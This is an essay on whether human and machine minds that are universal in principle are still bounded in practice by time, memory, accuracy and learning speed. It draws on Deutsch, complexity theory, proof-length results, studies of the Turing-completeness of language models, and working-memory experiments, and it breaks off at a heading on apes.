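# Universal in principle, limited in practice: how far finite time, memory, accuracy and learning speed bound human and machine minds

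## The claim that humans can understand anything, and the reply from limited resources

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, holds that human beings can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He calls a mind with this ability a universal explainer. If he is right, an extraterrestrial or a computer program might think faster and remember more than people do, but it could not have any idea that people are incapable of grasping. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated, by contrast, that parts of reality may lie beyond human brains, just as quantum theory lies beyond a chimpanzee's.

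The main reply to Deutsch is that even if humans can understand anything in principle, their limited resources restrict what they understand in practice. People live for about eighty years, can keep only a few things in mind at once, make mistakes and learn slowly. A person with endless time and paper could perhaps understand everything, but an actual person might still understand so much less than a better-equipped mind that the principle would hardly matter.

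### Turing machines and universality

Both positions rest on an idea from the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing wanted an exact definition of a mechanical method, a procedure that someone can carry out by following rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he started from the picture of a child's exercise book marked off in squares. His imaginary device, the Turing machine, has a paper tape divided into squares and a head that reads one square at a time. The head can erase the symbol there, print another, and move one square left or right. A finite table of rules, which we would now call a program, determines what the machine does next.

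A very small table is enough to add one to a binary number, which is written with only the digits 0 and 1. The head starts at the rightmost digit. If it finds a 0, it prints a 1 and stops. If it finds a 1, it prints a 0, moves one square left and applies the rules again. If it finds an empty square, it prints a 1 and stops. These three rules turn 111 into 1000, and they also work on a number with a million digits.

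Each table does one job. Turing showed that a machine with the right table can read the table of any other machine and do whatever that machine would have done. Such a machine is universal, meaning it can compute anything that any Turing machine can compute. This is why one laptop can run both a chess program and a payroll program. People are universal too, at least when they have something to write on. The logician Alonzo Church observed in 1937 that a human calculator with pencil, paper and explicit instructions is a kind of Turing machine.

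The tape of a Turing machine has no fixed end. At any moment it holds only a finite number of marked squares, but the machine can always use another. No physical object is like that, but the definition requires it. If Turing had fixed the tape at a hundred squares, the three rules for adding one would fail on any number too long to fit, even though the rules were correct. Each length of tape would have its own list of solvable problems, and no machine would be universal, because a machine with more tape could always solve more problems. Leaving the tape open let Turing separate what a method can do from how much paper is available. He put no limit on the number of steps either.

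Turing's model of computation has unlimited paper, but the human part is finite. He justified his machine's finite table by saying that "the human memory is necessarily limited".

So universality always depends on having unlimited time and memory. In-principle universality means the ability to compute anything computable, or to understand anything explicable, under that condition.

### Deutsch's argument

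In a 2012 essay (abridged version in Oxford Martin School, 2012), Deutsch writes that the known laws of physics entail the universality of computation. This means that a general-purpose computer can be programmed to imitate anything a physical object does, to any desired precision, "provided it is given enough time and memory". Brains are physical objects, so a computer could in principle do what a brain does.

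Deutsch gave the rest of the argument in January 2022, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in *David Deutsch*, why he expects artificial minds to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. He answered that brains are themselves universal hardware, able to run any program and limited only by speed and memory capacity, both of which technology can extend. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he said, people can use it, or the technology behind it, to think as fast. He had made the same point in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), citing a remark he credits to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

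That leaves Rees's worry, which is about a difference in kind. Perhaps the extraterrestrials have a piece of brain adapted to concepts beyond quantum mechanics, and no amount of extra memory would make up for lacking it. Deutsch's answer to Patel uses love as an example. If love depends on a particular part of the brain, that part works by sending electrical signals to its neighbours and changing the concentrations of chemicals around it. For somebody born without it, an implant could compute which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, and that person would then love as others do. The same argument applies to a module for mathematical insight, or to whatever the extraterrestrials have, because any such faculty is a computer whose program a universal machine can run.

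The argument so far concerns hardware. An ordinary laptop is universal in Turing's sense but explains nothing, so a universal explainer also needs the right program. Deutsch makes a different argument for this part, which the book presents as a dilemma. If humans supposedly can't understand something because they lack speed or memory, computers can supply more of both. If no automation could remedy the incapacity, then claiming it exists amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable, which he regards as no better than an appeal to the supernatural. He told Patel that anybody who declares a thing impossible must explain why. Mathematicians have done so for undecidable propositions, which no general method can settle, but he does not think this result undermines his view. In his view, if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, physicists would write it as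 f(x), lose some predictions, and go on to study its properties.

The hardware half of the argument is strong, because it depends only on brains being physical and physics being computable. The software half is weaker, because it puts the burden of proof on doubters, and Deutsch concedes that no experiment could refute it. He is also more tentative about it in print than his followers tend to be. In the book, he guesses that the attributes of a person arrived together, in one jump to universality, and says he knows of no plausible argument for separate levels.

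His view of apes follows from this. In the 2012 essay he cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which he takes to show that apes copy useful behaviour from one another without understanding what it is for. He says people can explain and apes cannot, and he calls this difference qualitative. Yet he told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind after intricate changes at the level of neurons. He granted that an ape has far less memory than a person, but did not think this would matter much, since people use only a little of their memory at any one time. On his account, the ape–human gap (the difference in what apes and people can understand and do, including what nobody can teach an ape) comes from the program and hardly at all from the amount of hardware. He similarly attributes most differences between people to culture and to what each person wants to learn.

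Deutsch also concedes that time and memory limit what minds can do. He told Patel that he doesn't "really mean any" when he says that a brain can run any program. He and Patel could in principle have any conversation, but both will probably be dead in a hundred years, so they can have only a limited number. The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and the number of possible routes grows extremely fast as the list gets longer. Deutsch said that people could not solve many such problems in the age of the universe. No computer could simulate the whole universe either, because it would lack the memory and time. He does not see these limits as exceptions to universality. He thinks that one understands universality only after separating limits of time and memory from limits on what a machine can compute at all.

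### The reply, and four bounds

Deutsch separates what a mind can understand in principle from what it can actually do with the time, memory, accuracy and learning speed it has. The reply keeps this distinction but concerns the second, resource-bounded competence. Two minds could be equally universal in principle and very unequal in resource-bounded competence.

Four bounds matter most for people. The plainest is lifespan. A working life of fifty years at two thousand hours a year comes to a hundred thousand hours, and one person will not finish anything that needs more. Another is working memory, the small amount of information that a mind can hold and manipulate at once. A library can store a theory of any length, but a reader has to hold two parts of it in mind together to see how they relate.

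The per-step error rate is the probability that a single step in a chain of reasoning or action is wrong. Small rates become serious over long chains. Somebody who gets 99 steps in 100 right will complete a chain of a hundred steps without a slip a little more than a third of the time, if the slips are independent and nobody catches them. (People do catch them, which is why the rate alone does not settle how far a person can get.)

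Learning speed is the amount of practice or time a mind needs to reach a given level of mastery. Together with lifespan, it limits what a mind can master. If a subject would take an ordinary student two hundred thousand hours to master, that student will die before mastering it. A student who learned three times as fast and started at, say, twenty would master it with decades to spare, but the theory of computation would not distinguish the two students.

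Linguists have used a similar distinction since the 1960s. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in practice, where limited memory, distraction and errors interfere. For example, "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical and means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. Most people fail to follow it on first hearing. Chomsky would say that they know the rules but run out of memory when applying them.

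Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn drew a direct link to Turing in 1988, in a passage highlighted by a writer at the blog New Savanna (2022). They argue that classical theories assume a functional distinction between memory and program, as in a Turing machine, whose tape has no length fixed in advance. One can add tape without changing the program. Similarly, a listener with pencil and paper can untangle the sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog without learning any new grammar.

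Chomsky's "competence" is the idealised ability, so it corresponds to in-principle universality. Resource-bounded competence, despite its name, corresponds to his "performance". Accepting his distinction does not commit anyone to Deutsch's conclusion, and Chomsky himself came to divide questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they may not be. The mouse sentence is an easy case for Deutsch, since a reader can work it out in a minute with a scrap of paper. A subject that takes two hundred thousand hours to learn is a harder case, and whether tools can lift that kind of bound is disputed.

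### LeCun and Hassabis

The two ways of talking came into public conflict in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that human intelligence is highly specialised and that people's sense of their own generality is "simply an illusion". His example was chess, which he thinks people play terribly because they cannot search the tree of possible moves fast enough and have too little memory to hold it.

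Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the architecture of a general system can, "in theory, in the Turing Machine sense", learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and the large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He found it amazing that people invented chess at all, and attributed Magnus Carlsen's imperfect play to finite memory and limited time to decide.

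That last remark is nearly LeCun's own explanation. Hassabis was describing what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while LeCun was describing what it does with the resources it has. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored in February 2026, makes this difference explicit. He and his co-authors doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete (universal in Turing's sense), but they are willing to grant it because they think it misses the point. With finite memory, time and attention, they write, people "handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They propose judging intelligence by how fast it adapts to new tasks, which is close to learning speed.

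Humans can handle only a tiny fraction of all functions, but this is poor evidence for a gap between minds, because every finite system has the same limit, including the best conceivable AI. Almost all functions have no finite rule that generates them, and the same is true of infinite decimals, which were Turing's own example. Deutsch could fairly say that a function with no rule offers nothing to explain. Chess is better evidence, because another finite machine does beat Carlsen, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that such a program is not hard to write.

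They also combine two separate claims. The first, a version of Rees's worry, is that evolution tuned people for some kinds of task and left them unable to adapt well to others. Deutsch's argument about the missing bit of brain is a reply to this claim. The second is that people have too little time and memory for most of what they could in principle do. Deutsch's argument does not rule this out, as his own remarks about the travelling salesman show.

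Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer, said in Tenerife in October 2026 that people may come to live alongside systems that understand things they never will, just as rats will never understand prime numbers, according to Infobae's *Geoffrey Hinton advierte sobre el futuro* (2026). Deutsch would answer that people have the program for explanation and rats lack it, so extra speed and memory could not create a second such divide among minds that have the program. He may be right about rats and apes, but a gap between people and machines could be as wide in practice for a different reason. A machine and a person might both run the right program and differ only in how long they last, how much they hold in mind, how often they make mistakes and how fast they learn. Could those differences alone leave the person as far behind the machine as apes are behind people now?

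## Formal results: what can be computed and what can be computed in time

Computer scientists have worked out in some detail what extra time and memory make possible. Turing's work founded computability theory, which separates problems that some program can solve from those that no program can solve, however long it runs. Computational complexity theory came a generation later, when people had real computers and had to wait for answers. Complexity theorists study how fast the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets bigger.

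The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) complains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that philosophers absorbed computability theory but mostly ignored complexity theory. He argues that almost every problem people want to solve is computable, so what matters is whether anyone can solve it in a feasible time. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Recovering the prime factors from the product takes vastly longer by any method he knew of for ordinary computers, and most internet cryptography relied on that difference. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its steps grow no faster than some fixed power of n (polynomial growth), and inefficient if they grow like 2ⁿ, doubling each time n increases by one (exponential growth). The labels can mislead, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would count as efficient, but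 such methods are rare.

Aaronson thinks the gaps that complexity theorists study are "so vast that one has to consider them qualitative gaps as well". He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. This gap is between two tasks, and fast and slow readers alike can do the first but not the second. The comparison therefore does not show that a difference in resources between minds could match the gap between apes and humans.

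Aaronson also shows that a program can be possible in Turing's sense and still be impossible to build. The mathematician Roger Penrose had claimed that no computer could match human mathematical insight. In reply, Aaronson supposes that a judge exchanges at most 10²⁰ bits with a machine before deciding whether it thinks. A table could in principle list every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply a person would give at each point. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program that looks up its replies there is possible in Turing's sense. Anybody who thinks that machines cannot converse like people therefore has to argue about resources. A similar argument applies to Deutsch's universality. A finite life contains a finite number of thoughts, so a big enough table would cover them all without understanding any of them. Over one lifetime,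 the advantage of a universal program is that it is small enough to fit in a head.

### A lifetime's budget of steps

Someone who lives for eighty years and is awake for sixteen hours a day has about 1.7 billion waking seconds. Suppose this person spends all of them reasoning about which combination of n ingredients makes a drug work, checks one combination a second, and has no better method than trying them all. There are 2ⁿ combinations. With thirty ingredients that is 1.07 billion, few enough to check in a lifetime. Adding one more ingredient doubles the number to 2.1 billion, which is too many.

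A machine that takes a billion steps a second for the same 1.7 billion seconds gets to sixty. Each extra ingredient doubles the work, and a billion is only about thirty doublings. On other tasks the same machine does far better:

| Task | Steps for n items | Largest n for the person | Largest n for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every ordering | 1 × 2 × … × n | 12 | 19 |
| Try every combination | 2ⁿ | 30 | 60 |
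| Compare every item with every item | n² | about 41,000 | about 1.3 billion |
| Look at every item once | n | about 1.7 billion | about 1.7 billion billion |

So the machine is a billion times faster and its lead is anything from seven items to a factor of a billion. Asking how far ahead it is makes no sense until somebody names the task. (One step a second is a guess, but it matters little for the searches. Ten steps a second would raise the person's thirty to thirty-three.)

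Extra speed helps least on problems where the time needed grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Aaronson writes that all experience suggests the problems complexity theorists call intractable are at least as hard for people as for computers. If understanding the world were mostly a matter of blind search, a much faster mind would get only a little further than we do. It would have a much larger advantage on tasks where the time needed grows slowly but still exceeds a human lifetime, such as reading everything written on a subject or comparing each result in a science with all the others.

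The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used this kind of arithmetic to argue against a common philosophical view of rationality. On that view, a rational agent's beliefs are all consistent, and the agent accepts everything that follows from them. A truth table checks consistency by listing every combination of true and false beliefs, so each new belief doubles the number of lines. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. It could not finish checking 138 independent beliefs in twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe. He concluded that a rational agent must draw some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences its beliefs support. In a 1984 article he had already argued that a quick rule of thumb that is sometimes wrong can be more rational than a correct procedure that never finishes.

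Cherniak's argument applies to anything made of matter. His imaginary computer is far faster than any existing brain or machine, yet it could not check 138 logically independent beliefs for consistency by truth table within the age of the universe. A mind a billion times faster than ours would therefore have to use shortcuts too. The argument does not settle how much two finite minds can differ in ability.

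In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued that limits on computing time should constrain theories in psychology. Psychologists often explain an ability by proposing a function that the mind computes, such as one that takes what the eyes receive and works out which objects are present. Van Rooij argued that they should reject any proposed function that a finite brain could not compute in a realistic time. Many researchers had taken "realistic" to mean polynomial time. She thought that was too strict, because for some problems the computing time grows faster than polynomially only in one quantity, k, and grows polynomially with the overall size, n.

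Suppose a problem takes 2ᵏ × n steps, where n is the size of the input and k is the size of the hard part. With k at 10 and n at a million, that is about a billion steps, which the lifetime budget covers. So a person may be able to handle enormous inputs in a domain that looks intractable, provided that k stays small. The machine from the table could handle a million items with k at 40. If k were something like the number of ideas that have to be considered jointly, that would be a large difference, and the mathematics does not rule it out.

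### Griffiths's three limitations

If finite minds need shortcuts, their limits should help explain what they are like. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Thomas Griffiths (2020) tries to derive familiar features of human intelligence from three limits. People have limited time for both survival and learning, and whatever one person learns has to come from well under a million hours of experience. They have limited computation, because each has one brain of fixed capacity. They have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

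Griffiths argues that limited time forces people to learn from a few examples. Someone who had to see thousands of tigers before recognising one would not have survived. Learning this fast requires inductive biases, which are leanings towards some conclusions before seeing the evidence. Fixed computation forces people to break problems into subgoals. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in twenty moves or fewer, but according to Griffiths the shortest solutions are stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers need about fifty moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet.

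Dividing a problem into subgoals can save more time than a billionfold gain in speed, provided the parts are independent. Searching all combinations of sixty items takes the billionfold machine most of its eighty-year lifetime budget. If the items happen to fall into three independent groups of twenty, a person can search each group separately, which takes about 3.1 million steps in total, or 55 waking days.

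Griffiths argues that limited communication explains language, teaching, writing and institutions. This limit is separate from the four bounds on a single person, and differs from them because people have spent thousands of years working around it, so no one person has to rediscover algebra. Machines can avoid this limit, since their makers can copy what one system has learned directly into another. Machines need not have the other limits either. Griffiths notes that AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best human players of the board game Go, trained on many human lifetimes of simulated play. The text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take more than five thousand years to read aloud without a break.

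Griffiths expects machine intelligence to be different from human intelligence, but he does not try to say how much better or worse it would be. One of his examples bears on the dispute about understanding. Go experts found some moves by computer programs alien because they could not name a goal that the moves served. Griffiths thinks this makes sense, because such a move offers only a small expected advantage many steps later. Deutsch could say that if the move has no shorter reason, there is no explanation for anyone to miss. His critics could reply that there may well be a reason, but one too long for a person to follow.

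### Short proofs and impossible ones

Mathematicians can sometimes prove how long a proof has to be. George Boolos's *A Curious Inference* (1987) gives a famous example with five premises. Three of them define a function f of two whole numbers that grows very fast: f(1, x) is twice x, f(2, x) is 2 to the power x, and f(3, x) is a tower of x 2s, each the exponent of the one below it. The value of f(3, 4) is 65,536, and f(3, 5) has 19,729 digits. The other two premises are that the number 1 has a property D and that whenever a number has D, so does the next number. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

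Most people see at once that this follows. If 1 has property D, and the number after any number with D also has D, then all numbers have D, including f(5, 5), however large it is. But this argument uses an idea that the five premises do not contain, and first-order logic, the standard system, allows statements about all numbers but not about all sets of numbers. A reasoner with only the premises and the first-order rules has to go step by step: 1 has D, so 2 has D, so 3 has D. Some shortcuts exist, but Boolos showed that any such proof must contain at least as many symbols as the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 2s. A tower of only five 2s is already far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is something like 10⁸⁰.

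In second-order logic, where one can also talk about all sets, the proof takes about a page. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and, along with any number, also contains the next. N is the collection of things that belong to every inductive set. One shows first that f(1, x) is in N whenever x is, and then that if f(n, x) is in N whenever x is, so is f(n+1, x). Applying the second result four times shows that f(5, x) is in N whenever x is, so f(5, 5) is in N. The things with property D form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has D.

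Both sides of the argument about universality can use this result. A reasoner confined to first-order rules could prove the conclusion in principle, but the proof would take longer than the universe will last. The claim that humans could understand some distant theory in principle may be just as useless in practice. Yet a single concept, which a student can learn in an afternoon, removed the obstacle. Deutsch's supporters can add that faster hardware would not have helped, because without the concept even a machine a billion times faster would come nowhere near finishing the proof.

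Kurt Gödel had stated the general result in 1936, in a two-page note on the length of proofs. He considered a series of formal systems. The first can express statements about all numbers, the next about all sets of numbers, the next about all sets of such sets, and so on. Each system proves theorems that the one before it cannot. Gödel claimed that moving to a higher system also shortens the proofs of some theorems that were already provable. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many theorems, provable in both systems, whose shortest proof in the lower system is longer than f(n), where n is the length of the shortest proof in the higher one.

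Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published a simple argument of this kind in 1971, given here with proof length counted in symbols. It starts with a sentence A that the higher system proves and the lower one cannot. For any sentence B, the higher system has a short proof of "A or B", because it can prove A and then add "or B". The lower system also proves some of these combined sentences. If a computable function limited how much longer the lower system's proofs had to be, a program could take any B, compute the limit, try all the lower system's proofs up to that length, and settle whether the lower system proves "A or B". That would also settle whether B follows from the lower system plus the assumption that A is false. A theorem that builds on Turing's and Church's work rules out any program that does this for every B, so no such function exists.

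There is no highest level, so at every level there are infinitely many theorems whose short proofs need ideas from higher levels. Whether this would let some minds far surpass ours depends on how hard those ideas are to learn, which Gödel's result does not address. The levels in his result are easy to learn, because someone who has grasped sets of sets can repeat the same step. Other concepts may take years, and a slow enough learner might never reach some of them.

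When resources are limited, lacking a concept can make some thoughts impossible even for a universal mind. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, argue that human minds are Turing-universal, partly because people can learn and reason about formal systems that are provably universal. They then imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it cannot form a thought that needs six. If it groups the six symbols into two named units of three, which psychologists call chunks, it can form the thought by combining just two symbols. Before it named those units, the mind could not even have considered the thought as a hypothesis.

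Machines need such concepts too. Aaronson's example is the pigeonhole principle, that 1,001 pigeons cannot go into 1,000 holes without sharing. People see why immediately. A standard solving program given the principle as a long logical formula tries one arrangement after another, and researchers have proved that large classes of such programs need exponential time. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), by Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues, reports a similar result for Boolos's inference. Programs that search for proofs in higher-order logic found a short one automatically, but only after the researchers had supplied a few suitable definitions. In that case humans contributed the compression, the rewriting of a proof in fewer steps by means of better concepts, but this need not always be so.

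### Are language models Turing machines?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most use a type of neural network called the transformer, which reads text up to a maximum length, its context window, and computes the next token. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a model that reads only a bounded stretch of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no tape. The same is true of a Turing machine with only a hundred squares of tape.

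Schuurmans gave Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, an external memory that it could read and write, and used it to carry out the steps of a very small universal Turing machine. He did not retrain the model, but used a set of prompts as the program. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans and colleagues, 2024) does without the separate memory. Its model reads from the front of its text, writes at the back and drops what it has read, so the text serves as the tape. The model must be able to write two tokens for each one it drops, because otherwise the tape could never grow.

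Many other researchers have claimed that transformers as a class are Turing-complete. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, found that most of their proofs idealise the model, either by letting the context window grow with the length of the text or by letting the numbers inside the network become more and more exact. Brosamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, describe an extreme example of the second kind, a 2020 proof that stores the Turing machine's entire tape in the digits of the network's internal numbers. A longer tape then requires more digits. Cui and colleagues object that such proofs describe a family of ever larger models, one for each input length, whereas a company releases a single language model with a fixed window and fixed precision.

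They argue that for a single fixed model, nearly everything depends on what happens when the context window fills up. They prove that a system that replaces the old text with a summary, as several coding assistants can do, has only a constant amount of memory unless it has further aids. It therefore cannot reliably check whether two strings of arbitrary length are the same, or whether a binary sum is correct. If the system instead appends each new token to the end and slides its window along, its memory grows with the length of the input. If it can freely read and write an outside store, it is Turing-complete. If it can run programs in an ordinary programming language, it is Turing-complete however bad the model is, because the language itself is Turing-complete.

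In the newest result, *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion. They prove that no single transformer with fixed precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its working. In a long enough text, rounding makes the signals that mark token positions repeat, and the influence of some tokens shrinks to exactly zero. They also show that an agent that runs the same kind of network in a loop is Turing-complete, because one turn of the loop can reproduce one step of any Turing machine. One part of the agent decides whether to stop, another carries out the next step, and a memory holds the result.

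Qiao and colleagues also tried the loop on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators, using three models well short of the best available. At 30 operators, the agents beat the same models working in one go by 18 to 35 percentage points. On short expressions the agents sometimes did worse, because every extra decision was another chance to make a mistake. They had proved that the system could run any program, but GLM4.5-air, the model they examined most closely, still got 17% of all expressions wrong as an agent, compared with 27% without the loop.

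People depend on outside memory in much the same way, and struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers without paper. Aaronson asks why an assessment of the human intellect should allow a pencil but forbid a computer. If both count, a person with a notebook, a language model with a memory and a cheap laptop are all universal in principle, so universality does not distinguish them. Cui and colleagues warn that Turing-completeness does not establish whether a model can learn a solution, generalise it or use it robustly. The proofs about language models concern only the hardware half of Deutsch's argument.

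### Worst cases and exact answers

Complexity theorists usually study the hardest instances of a problem and ask for exact answers, but in practice people rarely need to solve the hardest instances or get an exact answer. No known method solves every travelling-salesman problem quickly, yet in 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points on a chip layout. A person who tried every ordering could solve a problem with only 12 points in a lifetime. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect chess on an n-by-n board takes time exponential in n, but a program can beat every human without playing perfectly.

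Aaronson discusses this objection and others, such as that theorems about n going to infinity need not apply to any n that people care about. He has a decent answer on worst cases, which is that theorists now also study average instances. For some problems, including one that cryptographers rely on, a random instance is known to be as hard as the hardest. Approximate answers do not always help either. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij showed in 2011 that even a good approximation is intractable in general for Bayesian inference, a popular model of how people weigh evidence. Many of the basic claims also remain unproved, including the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. Aaronson thinks that people who reject a conclusion of complexity theory should at least say which assumption they reject.

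The objection still seriously weakens any attempt to infer the limits of human understanding from complexity theory, because scientists look for problems with structure and drop the ones without it. Aaronson himself suggests this may be why mathematicians have got so far even though finding proofs is intractable in general. The table's limit of thirty items applies only to someone who can find no structure in the problem.

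But the machine's limit of sixty items also assumes blind search, where a billionfold advantage in speed adds only thirty items. If most interesting problems have structure, a faster mind may gain far more than that, and it could also look for structure faster. The objection therefore weakens both the gloomy view of what people can understand and the comforting thought that everybody, machines included, soon reaches the same limit.

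## Laboratory experiments on people and apes: working memory and learning speed

The last section's lifetime budget assumed an invented person who takes one step a second, but psychologists have measured how much real people hold in mind and how fast they learn. Some have given the same tasks to chimpanzees, bonobos and monkeys. The gap between apes and humans matters to the argument because it is the only one of its size that anyone can study. If apes fall short of people mainly because they hold less in mind and learn more slowly, differences of degree can produce a very large gap. But if apes lack some ability altogether, as Deutsch thinks, nobody can infer from them what extra memory or speed would do for a mind that already has that ability.

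### How much people hold in mind at once

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller noted that people can repeat back about seven digits, letters or words after hearing them once. They recall about nine binary digits but only about five short words. If memory had a fixed capacity in bits, the drop would be far larger, because a word carries much more information than a binary digit. The limit therefore seems to be on the number of chunks, such as digits or words. Sidney Smith learned to hear binary digits in groups and give each group a name. In groups of three, 101 000 111 becomes 5, 0, 7. With groups of up to five, Smith could repeat back about forty binary digits.

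In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that seven items is too high an estimate of working memory's limit, because people stretch their memory by silently rehearsing a list or grouping its items as they hear them. He collected experiments that made this difficult by flashing the items too briefly, having people repeat an irrelevant word aloud, or stopping a list at an unpredictable point. In these conditions people held about four chunks. Cowan's later summary, *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts the limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults and says that it differs between individuals. *Working Memory as an Indicator for Comparative Cognition* (Hahn and Rose, 2020) notes that people with a larger working memory also tend to do better on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

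Holding four things in mind is easier than working out how they relate to one another. Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), with about thirty academics and graduate students who were used to reading graphs. The questions were about statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cake to frozen cake, but more strongly for chocolate cake than for carrot cake. If that difference between chocolate and carrot also depends on whether the cake has icing, the interaction is three-way. Participants saw a bar chart and an unfinished sentence describing it, and had to choose the words that made the sentence true. The researchers chose interactions because nobody can get the right answer by considering only a few of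 the variables at a time.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction people did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked. He warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task, overlook something and so make the wrong decision. Van Rooij's analysis in the last section depends on a quantity, k, staying small. If k is the number of ideas someone must consider together, the limit in these experiments was about four for experts without notes.

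Because the charts stayed in view, participants didn't have to remember the data, but they ran out of working memory for relating the variables. Paper would have helped, because anyone can work out a five-way interaction by repeated subtraction. With two options per variable, there are 32 bars. Subtracting them in pairs gives 16 differences, subtracting those in pairs gives 8, and after 31 subtractions one number is left, whose sign answers the question. Deutsch could fairly call this a limit on speed that pencil and paper remove. But someone who got the answer this way would still find it hard to see why the cakes came out as they did.

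### Chunking and its price

Practice is the other way to get around a small working memory. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a strong club player and a beginner positions from real games, each with about two dozen pieces, for five seconds. After one look the master put about sixteen pieces back in the right places, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner. So his general memory was ordinary, but he knew a large stock of familiar arrangements, and each took up one place in working memory as a single chunk. Chase and Simon identified these chunks by timing the players as they rebuilt a position. The players placed pieces that defended each other or stood in a common formation in quick succession, and a pause of more than about two seconds usually marked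 the start of a new chunk.

The experiment had only three players, so it could not establish much by itself, but many researchers have repeated it. Fernand Gobet and Simon later found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, presumably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

Simon and Chase estimated that a chess master knows about 50,000 patterns and has spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours looking at chess positions. They guessed 1,000 to 5,000 hours for a strong club player. Learning as many patterns as a master in one subject therefore takes between a tenth and a half of a working life.

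Chunks also do not carry over well to new material. K. Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon reported in 1980 that a student they called SF had raised his digit span from seven to almost eighty in about 230 hours of practice over a year and a half. He was a keen runner and remembered digits as running times, so 3492 became the time of a very fast mile. When the researchers switched from digits to letters, his span dropped back to about six, so his working memory had not grown. Chunking lets people get around the limit on working memory, but how far they get then depends on how fast they learn chunks. A mind that held eight things at once, or learned chunks ten times as fast, would get much further in the same number of hours.

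### Explanations that overload people

People can sometimes learn a useful concept they lack from a teacher, and the teacher might be a machine. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested whether people play a game better after reading rules that a program has worked out. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands. Nine territories lie on three islands, and a player wins by taking all of one island or three territories with the same resource. The winning lines are the same as in noughts and crosses, but few people recognise them.

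The program learned rules for winning in one, two and three moves. It relied on pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks on a line whose third place is empty. The rule for winning in two moves is to play so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none. The rule for winning in three is to make exactly one pair, such that after your opponent blocks it you have no pairs but can win in two. In full, this rule has seven clauses.

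Ninety people took part through an online platform, and Ai and colleagues analysed the 58 whose initial scores were middling. All of them saw practice positions with the correct answers, and half also saw the program's rules, in words and with marked boards. The rules improved play in positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028), made no difference for one-move wins, and worsened play for three-move wins (p = 0.005). Nobody in any group fully described the three-move strategy. Ai and colleagues think that people learned part of the rule and applied that part. They propose that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window", meaning that it is small enough to learn and takes less mental effort to use than solving the problem without it.

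This evidence is modest. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, a student group had only nine usable participants, and everyone finished within about an hour. Ai and colleagues suggest next introducing the three-move rule in stages, as a good teacher would. Still, the rule was a correct and explicit explanation of a children's game, and these people did worse with it than with no explanation, at least for that hour.

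### Working memory in apes

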